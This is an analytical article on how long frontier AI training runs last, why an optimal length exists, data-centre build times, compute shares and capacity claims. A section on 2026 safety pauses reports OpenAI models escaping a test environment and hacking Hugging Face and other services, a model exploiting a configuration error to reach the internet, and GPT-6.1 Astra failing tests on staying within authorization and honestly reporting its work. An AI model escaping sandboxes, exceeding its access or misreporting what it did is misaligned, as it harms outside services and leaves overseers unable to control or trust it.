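The 90-day figure for Apertus, a Swiss public project, is the team's estimate of how long the main run would take, overheads included, once the software is working properly. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which is 61 days of work for 4,096 chips, excluding failures, downtime and early performance problems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that pretraining lasted from March to early August 2025, first for the 70-billion-parameter model and then for one with 8 billion. A published "training time" could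 be any of these three measures, so it helps to know whether a developer has counted chip-hours or calendar days.

### How quickly runs have lengthened

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute at publication. Thirty-eight such models had a known or estimated training time.

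Across all notable models since 2010, training time grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year, compared with 1.4 for frontier language models. The rates differ partly because the longer list includes programs for vision, games, biology and weather, many of which train in a few days whatever the year. One of its three entries for 2025 is a Google weather model that took three days. Frontier language models also started from a low base in 2020, when GPT-3 took 15 days. Over five years, annual growth by a factor of 1.4 makes runs 5.4 times as long, while a factor of 1.2 makes them 2.5 times as long.

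Neither rate fits the largest recent runs well. Training time rose sixfold in the less than three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then stopped rising. If it had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, twice its listed time. Six models are too few to show that the trend has ended, and frontier runs since Grok 3 may have been longer. But forecasts that assume six-month runs today rely on the fitted line rather than on any frontier run with a known duration.

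### Why a longer run can lose to a later one

The reasoning behind a maximum length predates language models. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a long calculation should put off buying a computer. If the speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months, any calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine will finish sooner if the astronomer waits. For example, a 41-month job started after a year's wait takes 26 months on the new machine, so it finishes three months earlier than if it had started at once.

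Sevilla and colleagues applied the same idea to a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. The developer buys chips at some start date and trains until the deadline. Waiting means better chips for the same money but less time to use them. Write g for the yearly rate at which chips improve, S for the start date and T for the deadline. The computation finished by the deadline is then proportional to

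**e^(gS) × (T − S)**

The first factor grows with delay and the second shrinks. If the planned run lasts L years, a short delay raises the speed by a fraction g per year of waiting and cuts the remaining time by a fraction 1/L. Waiting pays as long as g is larger than 1/L, so the best length is

**L = 1 ÷ g**

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. Chips that improve by a third each year have a g of about 0.28, which gives a best length of 3.6 years. For a developer planning a five-year run, waiting a month would be worthwhile because it would use up 1.7% of the training time and make the chips 2.3% better. For a two-year run, the same wait would use up 4.2% of the time, which is more than the 2.3% improvement in the chips.

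Algorithms improve as well as chips. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and a developer that waits may also have more money to spend. When these gains multiply one another, their growth rates add up, and the best length for a training run gets shorter.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined yearly rate | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
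| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with chips added during the run | no single rate | 10.2 months |

The 14 months in the report's headline correspond to the second row. The report's introduction still gives a limit of under three months for developers who can't change their hardware, but the corrected figure in its table is 6.5 months.

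Epoch AI added the last row in May 2026. A developer that can add new chips during a run does not need to delay the start until more money arrives, because it can spend that money later. Counting only better chips and growing budgets, the best length therefore goes back to 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten it, because the model assumes that the developer keeps the training method it chose on the first day. Much of the computation comes from chips added late, so starting a little later loses only the work of the first, smaller batch and lets all the chips use a better method. With algorithmic progress included, the best length is therefore 10.2 months, shorter than the 1.2 years for a run whose budget never grows.

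Ettinger and colleagues describe a small expansion of this kind. If the Olmo team had waited for all 1,024 GPUs, the main stage would have taken about 40 days at the same speed per chip. The team instead started 9.5 days earlier on half of them and finished about five days sooner.

### The 2025 estimate

The 2022 figures used an old rate for algorithms, a 44-fold gain over seven years in image recognition. In its 2025 update, Epoch AI replaced this with a threefold yearly gain for language models and assumed that the computation available for a given price grows by 1.35 times a year. It left out rising budgets, on the grounds that developers can add chips during a run. The calculation is short:

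**1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months**

The estimated limit on training length is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That date depends on the fitted line. Starting from Grok 3's 90 days, training times would reach 8.6 months in the spring of 2028 at the same growth rate, or at the end of 2030 if they grew by a factor of 1.2 a year.

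The May 2026 formula suggests that leaving out budgets made the limit too long. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets, it gives a limit of about 6.6 months, even when developers can add chips. On the fitted trend, runs would have reached that length around August 2026.

Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithmic progress, because published estimates of it differ so much. The next table holds hardware growth at 1.35 times a year.

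| Yearly gain from algorithms | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 15.6 months |
| 2× | 12.1 months |
| 3× | 8.6 months |
| 6× | 5.7 months |
| 10× | 4.6 months |

Only gains that a developer has to adopt at the start of a run should count here. Better data accounts for a large part of recent progress, and a developer can switch to it partway through a run. Arcee trained Trinity Large on three successive mixes of 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, and the Olmo team saved its specially selected text for the end. If half of a threefold yearly gain, measured in logarithms, could be added during a run, the remaining gain would be 1.7 times a year, and the limit would rise from 8.6 months to about 14.

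### How sharp the limit is

A training run that misses the best length loses surprisingly little effective compute. The same formula gives the effective compute a run of any length reaches by the deadline, relative to the best possible run.

| Length of run | Effective compute at the deadline, relative to an 8.6-month run |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
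| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Training runs of six months to a year all come within about 6% of the best result, so this argument gives a developer almost no reason to prefer nine months to twelve. But it is a strong argument against two-year runs, because a rival with the same budget could start 15 months later and finish on the same day with more than twice the effective compute.

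The table also suggests why three-month runs are common. A developer that trains for three months instead of 8.6 gives up a third of the effective compute, but its cluster is free for other work during the remaining 5.6 months. The model does not include the value of that work.

### Testing the argument on past runs

In 2023, researchers tested the 2022 argument against Epoch AI's data. Only 95 of the 746 training runs had the necessary information, mainly because most of the others lacked a duration. The longest of the 95 lasted six months. This exceeded the tightest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months based on estimates at the time, but was consistent with all the other versions.

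They found little evidence that developers chose the length of their runs the way the model assumes. The average run used a GPU that had been on the market for about two and a half years and delivered roughly half as much computation per dollar as the best available. If developers had been trading time against better chips, longer runs in a given year should have used worse hardware, but in almost every year they did not. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and software progress is too unpredictable to plan around. The testers concluded with more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how developers have made these decisions, although they still found its upper limits plausible.

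One objection to this limit is that chips improve in jumps. Nvidia releases a new design every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually ends up buying the same chips. This is true, but even with no hardware progress, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives a limit of 10.9 months, compared with 8.6 months when hardware progress is included. Epoch AI acknowledges that it treats progress as smooth, but doubts that jumps would change the result much.

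A second objection is that the model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, although the developer can use, rent out or sell them afterwards. The testers also pointed out that developers cannot spread training over an unlimited number of chips, and that they have aims other than getting the most computation per dollar by a certain date.

Sevilla and colleagues had already discussed the deadline in 2022. They argued that because many developers start runs at different times, the largest new model in any given quarter will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. This argument holds only if the developers have similar budgets. The table of run lengths implies that a company with five times as many chips can train for a month and still have more effective compute than a rival with a run of the best length.

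In a later reply to the criticism, Jaime Sevilla defended the argument as setting an upper bound on the length of training runs rather than describing how developers choose it. He wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying release. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

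That is a reasonable position, but past runs hardly test it. The largest ones have lasted about a third of the supposed maximum, which would also be expected if developers were unaware of the argument. The best reason to believe in the limit is still the calculation behind it, which is only as reliable as its estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Rented chips and chips already paid for

Renting changes the calculation because a thousand chips for a hundred days cost about the same as ten thousand for ten days. A developer that rents should therefore wait as long as possible and then train briefly on very many chips. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their model does not apply to a renter that needs only a small part of the available capacity.

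The gain from waiting is small, though. If the computation available for a given price grows by a factor of 1.35 each year, a two-month delay makes a rented run only 5% cheaper. Frontier developers also need a large share of the biggest clusters, and a provider is unlikely to keep 100,000 networked chips idle for a customer who wants them for two weeks.

For smaller developers, budget can directly determine how long a training run lasts. Arcee AI could afford its 2,048 B300s for just over 30 days, so it designed a model it could train in that time. It chose an unusually sparse model, with 4 of 256 experts active for each token, partly because such a model trains faster.

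A company that owns its cluster is in a similar position once it has paid for the chips. It will use them for several years and many runs, so the price of next year's hardware has little effect on when it should start the next run. The benefit of waiting is better algorithms, and in the meantime the cluster can run experiments or answer users' requests. If that interim work is worth nothing, the limit is the 10.9 months already given for algorithms alone. The more the work is worth, the later the company should start and the shorter the run should be.

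### Continuing from an earlier model

A developer can make a new model by loading the saved parameters of an old one and continuing to train it, whereas the argument assumes that every new model starts from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.5 million GPU-hours of continued pretraining for the 70-billion-parameter model, a quarter of what the original Apertus run used.

A simple comparison shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose the earlier run used C₀ of computation, the developer has a further C to spend, and new methods are k times as efficient as the old ones. Starting again is worth kC in the old terms. Continuing with the old methods is worth C₀ + C, if the earlier training carries over in full. Starting again is better when

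**k > 1 + C₀ ÷ C**

The Apertus team had about a quarter of the original computation available, so starting again would have been justified only if its methods had become more than five times as efficient. For a developer about to use ten times as much compute as on its last model, a gain of just over 10% would justify starting again. Continued training therefore suits updates within a model generation, while a large increase in compute usually calls for a new run.

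Changing a model's design makes its existing parameters less useful. A model trained in one number format may not train well in another, and its shape may suit the memory and network of older chips. The clearest case is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained for 296 days while changing its design and adapting it to new versions of the game. OpenAI then trained another system from scratch using the final design. The new system needed about 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the original. The engineers could not have started with the shorter run, because they had learned much of what went into it during the long one.

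Saved states also make it harder to say how long a run lasted. After releasing Olmo 3, its team continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. OpenAI built several flagship models on the GPT-4o base, according to SemiAnalysis. One could say that the parameters of such a model have been in training for well over a year, even if no single run lasted more than three months. The argument for a maximum length applies to what a developer cannot change partway through, mainly the model's basic design.

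### Why developers stop sooner

Competition is the most obvious pressure to keep training runs short. A model still in training earns nothing, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime. Each additional month also adds a smaller proportion of computation. Extending a run from three months to four adds 33%, but extending it from nine to ten adds only 11%, and the developer may lose as many customers from a month's delay in either case.

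Long runs also put more at risk. A flaw in the data or the design may ruin months of work before anyone notices it. Hardware failures matter much less, because the run can return to a saved state. If, for illustration, each month brought a 5% chance of finding such a flaw, a three-month run would finish without finding one 86% of the time, and a nine-month run only 63% of the time. Arcee, a small company with one attempt, wrote in its account of its first large run that "we don't have infinite retries."

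Experienced teams have trouble too. *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeated spikes in the model's error during training. Going back to an earlier saved state stopped them only temporarily. The developers eventually found two changes that kept training stable, though they could not fully explain why these worked. On a fixed schedule, each such episode leaves less time for training.

Uncertainty about the future also favours shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues borrow from portfolio theory the idea that investors facing uncertainty should avoid locking up capital for long periods. A developer that trains for three months at a time can move its chips to a promising new method after each model, which is hard to do halfway through a year-long run.

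Shorter runs also let a team learn from one model before it designs the next. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, said that a developer needs experiments to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a large amount of computation to a run. Arcee trained two smaller models before Trinity Large and improved its data selection in between. It produced four models in six months for $20 million, including salaries and data. A single six-month run on the same budget would have given its engineers only one chance to find out what they had got wrong.

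## From building a cluster to releasing a model

A training run of about three months is one part of the wait for a new model. Before the run, the developer needs a building, electricity and working chips. Afterwards, it has to do reinforcement learning and safety testing. Construction time varies the most and can range from four months to more than three years.

### Power and construction

Waiting for electricity often delays a site. Connecting a large data centre to the American grid took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. The utility has to study the extra demand, buy equipment, build lines and substations, and obtain approvals. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive.

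Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes how this worked in Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate building programme. The builder, Crusoe, applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt power plant there and received it six days later. It then ordered 29 turbines in two batches, in December 2024 and June 2025, with a combined capacity of more than a gigawatt. Crusoe chose these turbines, which are adapted jet engines, because the larger ones used in grid power stations had waiting times of up to seven years.

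xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best-known case of fast construction. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, says that it and xAI built the site in 122 days, and that systems of this size can take "many months to years". Fortune (2024) reported in early September 2024 that xAI had chosen the site only in June. The two accounts don't quite fit, since 122 days before early September is early May. xAI probably began work before it made its choice public.

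Much of xAI's speed came from two shortcuts. It moved into a disused Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building. It also relied heavily on portable gas generators, as supercomputing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood records in his notes on the site. A developer starting from an empty field with no power supply is unlikely to build as quickly.

Gigawatt sites, several times the size of Colossus 1, take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range from construction to operation as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Many of the sites should reach full capacity within two years. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* likewise said the largest sites go from empty land to operational in under two years.

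Epoch AI counts these times from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or building work, so they leave out the search for land and power. The public announcement can come well after that search. For example, Crusoe filed for its Abilene permit five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate.

### Online, operational and at full capacity

The buildings on a large site start operating one after another, over months or years, so the site has no single opening date. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power for its equipment, while others wait until the first cluster of chips is running.

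Epoch AI records two dates after the start of construction. The first is when a building shows signs of operating. Epoch AI assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Workers use those five months to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. The second is when the whole site reaches one gigawatt, though the campus may still be unfinished.

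The time between a data centre's first operation and its completion can be longer than a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater would open its first phase in March 2026 and be fully operational 18 months later. It gave January 2028 for the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, and no completion date.

Abilene shows how much the choice of date matters. Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers* claims that, nearly two years in, the 1.2-gigawatt site had two working buildings with about 103 megawatts of computing equipment each, and a third that was finished but almost empty. The writer is a persistent critic of the AI industry and relies on unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, "operational" and "five-sixths unfinished" would both be accurate descriptions of the site.

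Plans can also change after building starts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* concludes that the seven American Stargate sites still have time to finish by 2029, but notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the seven is under way, has banned further data centres.

A developer can start training before the whole site is finished. In October 2024, xAI was training Grok on 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 while it doubled the number of GPUs there. By September 2025 the site had about 230,000, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

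Starting to train before a site is complete can produce a model sooner, even when the first phase is small. Suppose a quarter of a site's chips are ready now and the rest will arrive in 18 months. A developer that waits for the full site and then trains for three months finishes in month 21. The first quarter of the chips could do the same amount of computation in 12 months, finishing nine months sooner. In practice, a developer would probably train a smaller model in three or four months, because the methods used in a year-long run would be out of date by the end.

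### New chips and the first large run

When a site depends on a new generation of chips, the developer also has to wait for enough of them to be delivered. The H100 began shipping in autumn 2022, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, trained on H100s, about 21 months later. Cloud providers first offered racks of Blackwell chips in meaningful numbers around spring 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, trained on Blackwell, about 17 months after that. Both figures are upper limits on the time from a chip's availability to the first frontier model trained on it, because another developer may have trained one earlier.

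Epoch AI's median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A forecast that used this figure as the delay before the first such model would predict its arrival far too late.

Early deliveries of a new chip are small, and engineers need time to adapt their software to it. A model designed for the memory of the newest racks may be slow or expensive to run on older ones, so releasing it widely can require far more new chips than training it did.

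After the chips arrive, engineers look for faulty parts and bad connections, run small training jobs and then add more machines. The shortest published time for this stage is again from Colossus 1, where training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years*, the 19 days are part of the 122-day project, although some accounts made them sound like the whole project. NVIDIA does not say how many chips that first training used. Racks were still arriving, so it may have been a small fraction of the 100,000.

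Epoch AI dates the launch of Colossus 1 to August 2024. xAI released Grok 3, the model it built the cluster to train, six months later, in February 2025. Epoch AI lists 90 days of training for the model, so roughly half of those six months went on other work, such as expanding the cluster, testing and preparing the product.

### How much computing goes to a final run

Companies rarely use even a finished cluster for one model alone. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that less than half of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final training of released models, including both pretraining and later training. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

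| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu priced each of their models by reversing the compute identity:

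**cost of a run = training compute ÷ useful FLOP per chip-hour × price per chip-hour**

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining. Because companies pay for computing some months before a release, they matched each period of spending with the models published one quarter later. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which put final runs, including GPT-4.5's, at about $500 million.

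These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, for which one training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving those models out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services bought from others, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%. The article gives two ranges for utilisation in RL, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make RL more expensive and raise the shares.

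Denain and Wu also stress that they measured spending rather than FLOP. Engineers keep chips busier in final runs than in experiments, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. If final runs had a utilisation of 35% and everything else 20%, the 10% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would account for about 16% of the FLOP.

Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need to train its own model, which might take three months.

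These are shares of a year's spending, and a final run can take a much larger share of the chips while it lasts. A developer that spends a tenth of its computing for the year on one three-month run must give that run 40% of its chips for those three months. Dividing the cluster's speed by ten because "only 10% goes to training" would therefore make the forecast run four times too long.

Running models for users takes another large part of the computing. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, which is based on reports in The Information, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The other $5.6 billion includes staff as well as the cost of running Claude, so it doesn't show how Anthropic divided its chips between training and serving users. Developers also rent some capacity to other companies. Besides its lease to Anthropic, SpaceX rents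 capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### What a 25% share does to a run

The compute identity needs one more factor when a run gets only part of a cluster:

**duration = training compute ÷ (cluster speed × share of the cluster)**

If a developer uses 40% of a new cluster to serve users, 25% for experiments and 10% to generate training data, 25% is left for the final run. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s could do Grok 4's training computation in 145 days if it did nothing else. With a quarter of the chips, the same computation would take 580 days.

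Claims about growth are affected in the same way. If a new cluster is ten times faster than the old one, a model with ten times the training compute should take as long to train as its predecessor, say 90 days. But if the predecessor used the whole old cluster and the new model uses only a quarter of the new one, the run takes 360 days. To finish in 90 days, the developer could increase training compute only 2.5-fold.

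A developer could also give the final run the entire cluster for 90 days and do the other work during the rest of the year. The run would still use a quarter of the year's computation. Users can't wait that long, so a developer can do this only if it has other chips to serve them. Epoch AI says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Spending on that scale makes it easier to set one cluster aside.

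Safety measures now use some of the compute too. In 2026 OpenAI began to monitor all RL training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a great deal. If half of the chips in an RL run generate attempts and the other half train the model on them, monitoring increases the number of chips the run needs by about 10%.

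### From the end of training to release

Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a gap of about seven months. Developers rarely publish the date training ended, so the gap is unknown for most models.

The gap between the end of training and release is becoming harder to define. OpenAI's system card for o1, its first reasoning model, says that outside testers had access to snapshots from different stages of training, from early August to mid-September 2024 and again from October to early December. Because testing and training overlapped, the four months or so of testing did not add four months to the schedule.

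OpenAI had a testable version of GPT-6 Astra at least 27 days before it began releasing the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that the company would delay the release. By then, the model was far enough along for OpenAI to test its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the release began. OpenAI may still have been training the model for part of the time between those dates, because some of its training had stopped for two weeks that summer.

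### Safety pauses in 2026

A security incident, rather than a shortage of chips, caused the delays at OpenAI in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped research work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

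On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold. OpenAI did not say when it put the large run on hold, but if it did so in late July, the hold lasted about five weeks.

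That run was meant for later versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did postpone parts of Astra's development and release, partly to strengthen protections against cyberattacks by its users.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also cut off internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

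GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed longer. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but called this off in late September after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

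OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so users got an improved Astra between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on the planned day.

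| What OpenAI held up | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned RL run | At least ten days, probably several weeks | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

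The two training pauses add up to 25 days, about a quarter of the length of a typical frontier pretraining run. They probably wasted less than 25 days' worth of computing, because OpenAI describes the August pause as a pause in RL, and chips not being used for RL can still do pretraining or serve users. Even so, OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

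OpenAI has not said whether the large run that restarted on 28 August went into GPT-6.2. The release came 81 days after that restart, and training stopped for 11 of those days, so the run and the final tests would have had to fit into 70 days, which is possible for an RL run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results with fewer output tokens, which could come from improved training methods as easily as from more computation.

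### An illustrative timeline

The table combines the stages, in months from the start of construction. The fast case is a site like Colossus 1, with an existing building and its own generators. The slow case is a gigawatt site at the long end of Epoch AI's range, where the developer waits for the whole site to be finished before starting training.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Power, construction and delivery of chips | 4 | 43 |
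| Testing and expanding the cluster | 0.5 | 3 |
| Pretraining | 3 | 6 |
| RL and other later training | 1 | 3 |
| Final safety testing and release | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **9.5** | **59** |

In the slow case, pretraining takes six months because the developer uses only half of the cluster for a run that would take three months on all of it. The last four months include two for testing the model and two for replacing a version that fails, as GPT-6.1 did. The times for testing the cluster and for RL are assumptions, because developers publish little about either.

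The fast total is close to what xAI achieved. It released Grok 3 about nine and a half months after early May 2024, when the 122 days appear to have begun. No frontier developer is known to have followed the slow path from beginning to end, and most would not choose to. If the first phase of the slow site opened 18 months before the rest, the developer could train a model on that phase alone and release it after 41 months, but would have less computation for training.

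The fast and slow cases differ by 49.5 months, and construction accounts for 39 of them. So when forecasting for a site that is still an empty field, the state of its power supply matters more than the expected length of the training run. Once the chips are in place, the remaining stages take 5.5 months in the fast case and 16 in the slow one.

In the meantime, developers keep releasing models trained on their older clusters. If a new flagship appears two or three months after a large site starts up, the developer almost certainly did most of the training elsewhere.

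## Capacity claims checked against the arithmetic and the outcome

A capacity claim is usually a sentence or two from an executive in an interview or a social media post. Five questions help to turn it into something a reader can check:

1. What grows by the stated factor: cluster speed, training compute, parameters or effective compute?
2. Which model or cluster is the baseline?
3. How long will the training run last?
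4. How many chips will the run use, of which kind, and when will they be installed?
5. Which number format and utilisation does the claim assume?

If a capacity claim leaves out only one term of the compute identity, a reader can calculate it from the others. Usually two or three are missing. The reader can then fill the gaps with typical values, such as a 90-day run on every chip at 40% of the 16-bit peak, and compare the result with the claim. If they differ greatly, it is fair to look for another reading that would make the claim true.

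### Inflection: a hundred times the frontier in 18 months

Inflection AI was a Californian start-up led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s. That September, Suleyman told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that Inflection's models would be "100x larger than the current frontier models in the next 18 months." He said that Inflection had 6,000 H100s running and would have all 22,000 by December, and that people could work out what it would be able to train by the following spring and summer.

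At 40% utilisation, 22,000 H100s deliver 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A run that started on 1 January 2024 would have used about three times GPT-4's training compute by April and nearly seven times by July. If Inflection had used the whole cluster to train one model for 18 months, the run would have used 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20 times as much as GPT-4. Reaching 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken more than seven and a half years.

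The delivery schedule was also doubtful. Suleyman said Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 H100s a month. At the faster rate, a cluster of 6,000 chips in September would have grown to about 12,000 by December and not reached 22,000 until the following May. To finish in December, Inflection needed a much larger delivery near the end.

The claim also fails if the chips use a different number format. At 30% of its 8-bit peak, the cluster would have reached 29 times GPT-4's training compute in 18 months. To reach 98 times, every chip would have had to run continuously at its 8-bit peak for 18 months.

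The claim could be true with a different baseline. The table shows how long the cluster would take to perform a hundred times the training compute of several models that existed in 2023.

| Baseline | A hundred times its training compute | Time on 22,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.6 years |
| GPT-3.5, if GPT-4 took five times as much | 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 months |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 months |
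| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 41 days |

The GPT-3.5 row fits the 18 months exactly, and Suleyman gave the factor of five himself in the same interview. But GPT-4 had already been out for half a year, so GPT-3.5 was no longer the frontier. Wiblin also restated the claim twice with GPT-4 as the baseline, once as "10x or 100x" and once as a hundred times GPT-4's compute, and Suleyman did not correct him.

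Another charitable reading counts effective compute, but it multiplies two factors that can't apply to the same run. An 18-month run would use 20 times GPT-4's training compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, 18 months of progress would be worth a factor of 5.2, which brings the total to about 100. An 18-month run can't use that progress because it has to start with today's methods. A 90-day run beginning after 15 months would have 3.3 times GPT-4's training compute and methods about four times as efficient. Its effective compute would be 13 times GPT-4's, which agrees with the lower of Wiblin's two numbers.

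Suleyman applied this kind of arithmetic himself when he talked about other companies. He rightly dismissed predictions of a $10 billion training run because he couldn't see how to fit that much training into six months. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for later years, $10 billion buys six months on roughly 760,000 to 1.5 million H100s, and no company had a cluster close to that size. But using a hundred times GPT-4's training compute in 18 months would have needed 111,000 H100s, five times as many as Inflection planned, and would have cost $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion at the same prices. According to insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023), Inflection had raised $1.525 billion in total.

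### "Three times more compute" than GPT-4

When Inflection announced the cluster, Suleyman made a much smaller claim. He said the 22,000 H100s were about "three times more compute than what was used to train all of GPT-4," according to a Reuters report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs*.

The number fits a ratio of computing speeds, although the words "all of GPT-4" suggest a total amount of computation. The new cluster's 16-bit peak was 22 exaflops, which is 2.8 times the combined peak of 7.8 exaflops for the 25,000 A100s reportedly used to train GPT-4.

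One online commenter compared the quote to confusing watts with watt-hours. He noted that a cluster three times as fast could train GPT-4 again in a third of the time, or in the same time with a third of the cluster's chips. He was right about the wording, but the number is still useful for comparing runs of equal length. In the 95 days GPT-4 trained for, Inflection's cluster would have performed 3.4 times as much computation as GPT-4's training took.

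The two claims cannot both describe the same kind of run. A cluster that does about three times GPT-4's computation in three months would need years to do 100 times GPT-4's. A journalist could have found the problem by comparing Suleyman's June and September statements, without knowing anything about chips.

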